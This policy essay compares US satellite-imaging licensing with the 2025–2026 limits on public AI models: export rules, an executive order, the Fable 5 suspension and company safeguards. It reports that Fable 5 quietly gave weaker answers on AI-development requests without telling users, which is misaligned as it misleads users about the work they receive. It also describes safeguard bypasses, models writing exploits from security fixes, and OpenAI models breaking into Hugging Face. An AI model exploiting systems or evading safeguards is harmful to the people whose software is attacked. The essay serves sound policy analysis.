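No federal statute requires a company to get a licence before it offers an AI model to the public, whereas the 1992 Act requires one for satellite imaging. Limits on public AI have come from export law, government requests and the companies themselves. Most date from 2026, when new models became good enough at breaking into computers to worry federal officials.

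### Open-weight and hosted models

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone may download and alter them, and the maker cannot take them back. A hosted model stays on computers that its maker controls or rents. People never see its weights, but use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The maker can refuse a request, ask who is sending it, or switch the model off for everyone.

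| Limit | What it restricted | Who decided | Test | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Sending the weights of the strongest unpublished models abroad | Commerce Department | Computing used in training, adjusted for the best open-weight model | Commerce dropped enforcement in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Release dates of models with strong hacking ability, if the company agrees | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify | Classified tests of hacking ability | Still in force |
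| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Foreigners' access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Secretary of Commerce | None published | Commerce lifted it on 30 June |
| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Who could buy GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after government feedback on its list of customers | None published | General release on 9 July |
| Anthropic's restricted releases, from April 2026 | Who may use its Mythos models | Anthropic, with the government involved since June | Hacking ability | No general release of Mythos 5 by July |
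| Filters on Fable 5, from June 2026 | Risky requests | Anthropic | Automatic screening of each request | Anthropic tightened them in July |

### The 2025 export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the "AI diffusion" rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule rationed exports of advanced computer chips, but a shorter part put a new control on model weights.

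A company would need a licence to send abroad the weights of any "closed-weight" model (one with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bureau used the amount of computing as a stand-in for ability and said it would consider better measures. It set the threshold there because companies already stored smaller models around the world and foreign suppliers offered them too, so controlling them would not work. Commerce had given much the same reason in 2020 for leaving Tier 1 satellites alone.

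The bureau would normally refuse a licence, because anyone who stole the weights could send them anywhere. But companies based in the United States or 18 close partners could store weights in most countries without a licence if they met security requirements. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. That went further than satellite licensing, which binds only operators under US jurisdiction.

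Open-weight models needed no licence, whatever their size, and neither did closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight one. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it judged that the benefits of open-weight models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks "for now". It exempted the weaker closed models because it reasoned that nobody would bother to steal one when a better model was free.

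The second exemption set a moving threshold. It covered a closed model trained with fewer calculations than it would take to train one "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks," as the best open-weight model. Suppose the best open-weight model performed as well as closed models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, but one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would. If someone then released an open-weight model that matched closed ones trained with 6 × 10²⁶, the 5 × 10²⁶ model would be exempt too. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, said this let the scale "float upwards".

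The Kyl-Bingaman cap on the resolution of pictures of Israel works on a similar principle, but it changes only when Commerce publishes a finding, and it once lagged the market by eight years. Under the 2025 rule, an exporter could use official guidance to classify its own model or ask the bureau to do it. The rule also counted open-weight models from any country, whereas the satellite tests look for suppliers outside US control. An American company could therefore have released its competitors' older models from the controls by publishing a strong open-weight model of its own.

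The rule put no new restriction on apps and APIs. A customer in Brazil could have kept using the strongest American models over the internet, even if the maker could not store a copy of the weights there. The rule was the most carefully drafted American limit on AI models, but it governed where copies could be kept and did little to limit what the public could use.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for stifling innovation and downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status", but did not discuss the weights.

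A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes a formal rulemaking, and GAO knew of no steps towards one. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies would have to keep assessing their legal exposure until the government settled the matter.

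### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the text. Section 3 told officials to do two things within 60 days. They were to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack, with the NSA's director deciding which ones count as a "covered frontier model". And they were to design a voluntary framework under which a company could:

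- ask the government whether a model it was developing qualified;
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days;
- choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

The order's 30 days come before the company releases the model "to other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. The public would get the model after those partners, and the order doesn't limit how much later. A lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

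The order also bars reading section 3 as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company could refuse to take part without violating the order. But the order does not change agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The article calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The tests are also classified, so outsiders cannot check the line between ordinary and covered models, just as they cannot check the list of places that satellite fleets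 may not photograph too often.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either version, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no quick and reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

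The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the demonstration code.

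On this evidence, a foreign-availability test would have counted against the order, since a foreign buyer could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Commerce published nothing to contradict it. The stronger argument for acting is that one narrow gap in Fable 5's screen could be an early sign of a wider one. By Anthropic's own account, Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind that screen, and Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. That argument would justify a quick warning and a few days of testing, but it is less clear that it justified cutting off every foreigner on a few hours' notice.

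According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, Commerce cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' known hacking ability gave the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreigner in every country.

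Commerce had also not previously treated the use of a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would let the bureau control remote use as it does exports, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

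*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the best counterargument available to Commerce, that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A competitor can send a hosted model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could reconstruct its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

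Commerce withdrew the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day. Fortune's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

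When the public regained access, the product had a new filter that Anthropic had trained in cooperation with the government. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Commerce had named no condition for ending the order, so it is unclear which of these concessions, if any, it required. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in a statute.

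### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that at the government's request only a "small group of trusted partners" would get OpenAI's new model series at first. OpenAI had told the government who they were. Officials gave feedback on the names OpenAI supplied, according to another Fortune report, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

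The limit covered all three models in the series, from the powerful Sol to the cheap Luna. Sol had not crossed the top threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, it found flaws and parts of an attack but did not produce a complete working one. The middle model, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. All three did better at hacking tasks when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This may be why officials wanted all of them held back, but the officials did not explain.

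OpenAI released the series to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The company had said at the start that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

A White House official denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had granted permission, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decided when to release and that any testing was voluntary. Critics disagreed. On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think-tank post, argued that the supposedly voluntary order had turned out to be compulsory pre-approval. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser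 on AI, who described an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. By October, Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis, was also calling the result a de facto licensing system.

The official was right about the text of the executive order, which did not compel OpenAI to do anything and gave no agency the power to compel it. But Commerce had just used a different law to take a competitor's model off the market within hours, without a published standard. A company deciding whether to grant a government request would take that into account. Satellite companies are in much the same position when officials ask them to withhold images, except that they can at least read the procedure for a formal order.

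These are only two cases from one month, and they differ. Anthropic obeyed a legal order that applied to models already on sale, while OpenAI agreed to delay models it had not yet released. Still, both ended when officials were satisfied, and officials did not say publicly in either case what would satisfy them.

### Limits that companies set themselves

Anthropic had restricted a model two months before the government did. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. The organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

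This limit applied to the buyer. Anthropic was letting customers it trusted use a product that the public could not, much as the US government had kept the sharpest WorldView-3 pictures for its own use. But Anthropic made the decision itself, and it chose private organisations as well as public ones.

In June, Anthropic tried to sell Fable 5 without its dangerous ability. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of a harmful hacking task. If they find any, they stop Fable 5 from answering, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, and the user is notified. People can therefore use the full model for tasks such as writing a letter or a spreadsheet formula, but can get help with an attack only from the weaker one, if at all.

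The hard part is deciding where to draw the line, because finding a flaw is the first step both in repairing it and in exploiting it. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop three kinds of request:

- plainly harmful ones, such as a request to link several exploits into an attack;
- ambiguous ones, such as a search for weaknesses that might be for defence;
- some that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

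Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users. Because of the margin, a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only harmless material, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique was a trick of this kind. The real danger was a "universal" bypass, which would unlock many kinds of attack at once, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic thinks no model can resist every bypass.

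Resolution caps were cruder, because they blurred every picture on open sale, whatever the buyer wanted it for. A filter on each request restricts most users less, but it relies on the developer's judgement millions of times a day, and users may not know when it is operating. Fable 5 was an example in its first week. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, the model would recognise requests about developing advanced AI models and answer them less effectively without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these limits visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, welcomed the change but would have preferred no such limits.

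After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

1. how far it takes a user beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it works for;
3. how little effort an attacker needs;
4. how easily others could learn the technique.

The first point resembles a foreign-availability test, but it counts every widely available tool, American or foreign. The Amazon technique would have scored low on that point. On 30 June the scale was still a proposal, and it would not bind Commerce.

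By November Anthropic had released a newer pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### When a rival releases first

Companies' own safety policies have also taken competitors into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds for dangerous abilities, under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

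Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, or was about to, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The provision covered competitors that had not yet passed a threshold, much as PDD-23 in 1994 took account of foreign satellites that were still being planned.

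These clauses limit safeguards rather than models or buyers. The company that benefits from relaxing the safeguards also decides whether the condition has been met. Neither clause set a numerical test or required an outsider to confirm that the rival's model was comparable. A company can also rewrite its policy without anyone's approval, so the 2024 and 2025 wording may no longer apply.

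## Which satellite lessons apply to limits on public AI?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of satellite licensing with limits on public AI, so anyone comparing them has to rely on the history of each. The satellite history suggests five lessons. A cap tied to what foreign competitors offer lasts only as long as the American lead. A cap that nobody has to review stays in place after the reason for it is gone. Companies that sell to the government oppose its caps but give in to its informal requests. Limits with expiry dates and stated tests are easier to remove. A short delay can achieve much of what a ban would.

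All five lessons come from a business in which the company sells pictures and keeps the satellite. Hosted AI is much the same, because the company sells answers and keeps the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses a border in that case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Publishing a model's weights is closer to giving every customer a working copy of the satellite, so the lessons fit hosted models better than open-weight ones.

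### How far behind are open-weight models?

A foreign-availability test for AI would compare American hosted models with the best open-weight model, because anyone can download that model and no government can recall it. Estimates of the gap between the two range from a few weeks to a year.

The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, took the best open-weight model's score on an index that keeps one scale over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the top score to 368. The best American open-weight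 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index to estimate that open models lagged by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. That estimate is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required an outright higher score, the gap grew to six months.

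For a cap, the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability matters more than the general gap, because hacking prompted the limits of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it about level in hacking with a closed model released four months earlier. In October, after Z.ai had released the stronger GLM-5.3, Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months.

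Two well-known estimates of how far China trails the US in AI differ widely, but they could both be right because they concern different abilities. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Kimi K3 beat the best American models on a ranking for building the visible parts of websites, but did much worse in a joint government test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the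 engine that runs code inside Chrome, it never took full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average.

### What would the cap measure?

A resolution cap limits one number, ground sample distance (GSD), which officials can check, as Commerce did with sample pictures of Israel in 2020. AI has no equivalent measure.

Whether a Chinese model has caught up with American ones can depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack. An official who had written CyberGym into a cap would have found the American lead gone, even though it remained on ExploitBench.

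It also matters whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch plausibly suggests that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. A cap would strengthen the incentive to do so. A foreign company that wanted to embarrass Washington could train its model to the official test, while an American company would gain if its own model did badly. Private tests reduce both problems, but outsiders cannot check the results, just as they cannot check the classified tests that the June 2026 executive order set up.

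Tests also tend to miss some of what a model can do, because they record only what the testers managed to get out of it. AISI thinks its results slightly understate the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the overall score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it was based on ExploitBench alone, owing to how Moonshot hosted the model. Testers who underrate an American model will let it through a cap it exceeds, and if they underrate a foreign model, the cap will stay in place after the reason for it has gone.

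A model's abilities can also change after it is tested. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner considers the possibility that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A satellite can fly lower, as QuickBird did, and software can sharpen its pictures a little, but its camera sets a limit that engineers can calculate before launch.

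Commerce's 2020 rule may offer a way round part of this. Its test is whether one set of data is a "market substitute" for another, and customers can judge that without an agreed scale. In January 2025 the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. By the market test, then, substitutes arrived in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half later than benchmark scores had suggested. The test is harder to apply to a cap on hacking, because the relevant customers are attackers, who don't publicly report which models work for them.

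### How long would a cap tied to outside supply last?

Suppose Congress capped the hacking ability of publicly available American models at the level of the best model outside American control. On 1 January 2027, a company finishes a hosted model that exceeds the cap. If Barry's estimate holds, an open-weight model will match it about six and a half months later, in mid-July.

Officials would then have to test the newcomer and publish a finding. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, 31 days after the model's release. At that speed the cap would lift in mid-August. If officials took 14 months, as NOAA did for its 2018 review of foreign pictures of Israel, the company would wait until September 2028.

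| Outside models trail by | Finding takes | Cap lasts | Share of that time after the lead has gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months (general ability) | 1 month | 4 months | 25% |
| 3 months (general ability) | 14 months | 17 months | 82% |
| 6.5 months (hacking) | 1 month | 7.5 months | 13% |
| 6.5 months (hacking) | 14 months | 20.5 months | 68% |

If outside models trail by *g* months and an official takes *f* months to find that they have caught up, the cap lasts *g* + *f* months and serves no purpose for *f*/(*g* + *f*) of that time. DigitalGlobe led its foreign competitors by about seven years in 2014, so a slow official mattered little. When the lead is a few months, the cap is useful for most of its duration only if the official acts quickly.

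In practice the cap would keep rising as outside models improved. American companies could then sell the public only what they could build *g* + *f* months earlier, and a free foreign model would always be *f* months ahead of anything they were allowed to offer. Commerce rejected a milder version of this for radar satellites in 2020, reasoning that American companies could at best match the leading foreign competitors.

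The lesson carries over, then, and with more force. But three features of AI change the sum.

Keeping the best American models from the public might slow the followers and lengthen the lead, because distillation requires access to the better model. Satellite imagery was different, since selling a sharp picture did not teach a French company how to build a camera. If distillation explains much of the open models' speed, *g* would grow under a cap, and the estimates in the table would be too short.

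Foreign competition is also harder to anticipate in AI. Satellites take years to build and are launched in public view, so US officials could consider planned systems under PDD-23. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised its weights by 27 July, so officials who wanted to consider planned models would have had less than two weeks' notice of the weights.

On the other hand, the supply of an open-weight model can't lapse, because copies remain after a company publishes the weights. A foreign satellite company may go out of business, or its government may stop its sales in a war, so Commerce may have to revise a finding that an image is available. An official finding that an open-weight model is available would never need revising.

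### Caps that nobody reviews

The 2 m resolution cap on satellite images of Israel stayed in place for eight years after the reason for it had gone, because no rule required a review and the American companies did not press for one.

A broad cap on public AI would not be forgotten in this way. Commerce's order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered the company's main product and lasted 18 days. The risk is with narrow limits that affect only a few people, such as a filter that refuses certain questions about viruses or software flaws. Biologists and security researchers lose most from such limits, and they have about as much influence over a large AI company as the archaeologists had over NOAA. Researchers may also be able to switch to a foreign model, as a buyer in 2017 could order a French picture of Jericho. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American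 models do.

An AI cap can also become outdated in a way that the Israeli one could not. Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever systems are the largest and most expensive at the time, from rules aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching any fixed ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. She writes that the interval between needing a world-class computing cluster and needing one expensive gaming chip is often only a couple of years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that the interval is a year or less.

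A threshold written in computing power, like the 10²⁶ calculations in the 2025 export rule, would therefore go out of date. After a few years it would still cover large models whose abilities anyone could get from a downloadable model, and it would miss small models that had become dangerous. The outdated 2 m resolution cap was only too strict, but an AI threshold that isn't updated can be too strict for some models and too loose for others. The case for mandatory review is therefore stronger for AI than it was for satellites.

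AI officials are at least better equipped than satellite officials were. NOAA promised yearly reviews of the limit on imagery of Israel but seems to have lacked the staff. CAISI and AISI test new models within weeks and publish the results. But no public rule requires American limits to change in response, even if CAISI reports that a foreign open-weight model matches an American one.

### Companies that object and then comply

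For 15 years, DigitalGlobe asked for looser resolution caps while relying on the government for nearly half its revenue. According to Trajectory Magazine, its founder, Walter Scott, told a 2016 conference that the official attitude was like the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went round in 1940. In 2026 Planet, which also depends on defence and intelligence customers, withheld its pictures of Iran at the government's request.

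OpenAI did something similar in June 2026. According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, the company limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration, and objected in the same announcement to the practice becoming routine.

The source of the pressure differs, though. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and attribute it to coding and similar work, so government contracts are presumably a much smaller share of its business than of Planet's. *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, also describes Anthropic's court battle with the Pentagon, a customer that wants to put the models to any lawful use. Anthropic objects that this could include mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. No American satellite company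 has publicly fought the government in this way.

Washington's hold over AI companies comes more from its legal powers. According to HSF Kramer, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners and gave it 90 minutes. Such an order is practical for a hosted model because the company can switch it off everywhere at once. Planet could likewise hide two weeks of pictures it had already taken. Neither company could have recalled what customers had already downloaded.

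For the same reason, requests to American hosts do not cover models that nobody can withdraw. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the administration's voluntary framework does not cover open-weight models. Congress and the White House have not filled the gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

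The satellite record offers little precedent for companies seeking limits on their competitors. American image companies wanted their own limits loosened and had no power over those on French companies. A hosted AI company that loses customers to free models might want those models limited. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. He may well be right about the danger, but officials should also consider that OpenAI sells an alternative to those models.

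### Expiry dates and stated tests

Thirty-nine temporary conditions on American satellites ended in 2023 because they expired and the Secretary of Defense did not ask to extend them. The two AI limits of June 2026 had no expiry date and no published test, yet officials dropped both within three weeks. That counts against the lesson that limits need expiry dates, though it may only mean that large commercial stakes can have the same effect as a deadline for a while.

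There was no stated test for releasing Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, so nobody outside the government knows what persuaded officials, and the next company cannot prepare for the same questions. Satellite companies can read on eCFR what Commerce has to consider, including the burden on licensees, the benefit to national security, changes in technology, and the data available from other countries.

Z.ai set an end date for its own limit. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security companies tested the model in controlled conditions, and then published the weights. DeepLearning.AI's article contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models best at breaking into software, and have set no end date for that requirement.

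A limit that expires after two weeks works only if those in danger use that time to protect themselves. For satellite images, those in danger were mostly the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, whose troops and secret sites the images might expose. Armed forces can move or cover their aircraft, they know when a condition will end, and their own Secretary may ask for an extension.

An AI model capable of hacking can hurt anyone with a computer. The AI-safety advocate Henry Papadatos told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hospitals also can't ask Commerce to extend a limit for another year. If an AI rule copied the satellite rule's expiry date, it would need to assign an official to ask for extensions on their behalf and specify what evidence the official needed.

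The test would also need to define an equivalent model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The study comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI similarly says that users can circumvent the safeguards of any open-weight model by running it themselves. An attacker might therefore prefer a weaker open model to a stronger hosted one. If the test compared only ability, it would find no equivalent and keep the American model off the market, even though the attacker already had what he needed.

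### What a short delay can do

For pictures, a delay does most of its work by itself, as Sam Lair argued about Planet's 14-day hold.

Delaying public access to a model that can break into software protects people only if somebody repairs the software in the meantime, because the ability is as useful to an attacker in the fifth month as on the first day. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to try to get those repairs made. Just Security lists 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 more organisations, with $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Fasano and colleagues say that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and that models with similar abilities arrived about five months after the launch. The participants therefore had only a short head start.

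After a security flaw is fixed, the fix still has to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the risk during this delay in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model worked out which flaw each fix repaired and wrote a working attack on it. It succeeded against six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. If a victim simply opened a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

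Publishing fixes also creates a risk, because attackers can use each one to find the flaw it repairs. Ten thousand flaws found in a few months mean many such fixes. How long a delay is useful therefore depends on how quickly fixes reach people's machines, which is far easier for a browser that updates itself than for the software in a hospital or a water plant.

Z.ai's two-week delay could help, since the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But two weeks is too short to get most of the fixes installed. An AI delay has to be longer than a delay in satellite pictures to achieve as much, and it has to come before the weights are released.

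### The case for capping public AI

The best argument for a cap is that it gives society time to prepare. Toner calls the period between the first dangerous model and its free equivalents an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests that governments could use this period to train the operators of power grids and hospitals, help spread new defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large attack. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment to guard against engineered diseases. She supports limited efforts to delay the wide availability of a capability, including the existing practice of keeping new models private for some months.

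*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had set out the same idea a year earlier. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once an ability has spread to a given extent, and recommends it alongside controls on that spread. Commerce's 2020 satellite rule is a small example. It held back new kinds of image for up to three years in most cases, during which the security agencies were meant to adjust.

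A buffer of four to seven months seems long enough to matter. AISI describes it as preparation time, and the flaws Glasswing found show that defenders can do a good deal with it. A longer lead would give them more time. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the government extend the American lead by tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment and by helping companies stop distillation. The satellite record suggests a risk in tighter controls, since satellite executives thought strict export controls had pushed foreign governments to build their own satellites.

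The other strong argument is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Officials who cap a hosted model too tightly can loosen the cap within a day, but nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous model's weights. It therefore makes sense to wait before publishing weights, even on thin evidence. Satellite officials never faced quite this choice, because even an image they regretted allowing would become outdated.

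### The case against

Toner's essay is mainly an argument against permanent limits. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She argues that because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, such a policy would require monitoring more and more people and would become less effective. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until ordinary soil contained enough, and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

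Others think that even temporary limits can backfire. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written in the weeks after GLM-5.2's release, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the model gave attackers a nearly first-rate free tool just as Washington was restricting the best American one, Mythos. He complains that the limits kept Mythos from defenders. One incident supports him. Axios reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping.

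Critics of limits on public AI make nearly the same argument as the satellite industry's oldest one. Niels Provos, a security researcher, and Saif Khan, who helped to design American export controls, have both argued that limits on American models without a plan for foreign ones leave the distribution of open models to Beijing, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The 2020 satellite rule reflected the same fear and was meant to keep the United States the "flag of choice" for companies that photograph the Earth, in the words of the Federal Register (2020). Price also draws users to foreign models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed model that it matched.

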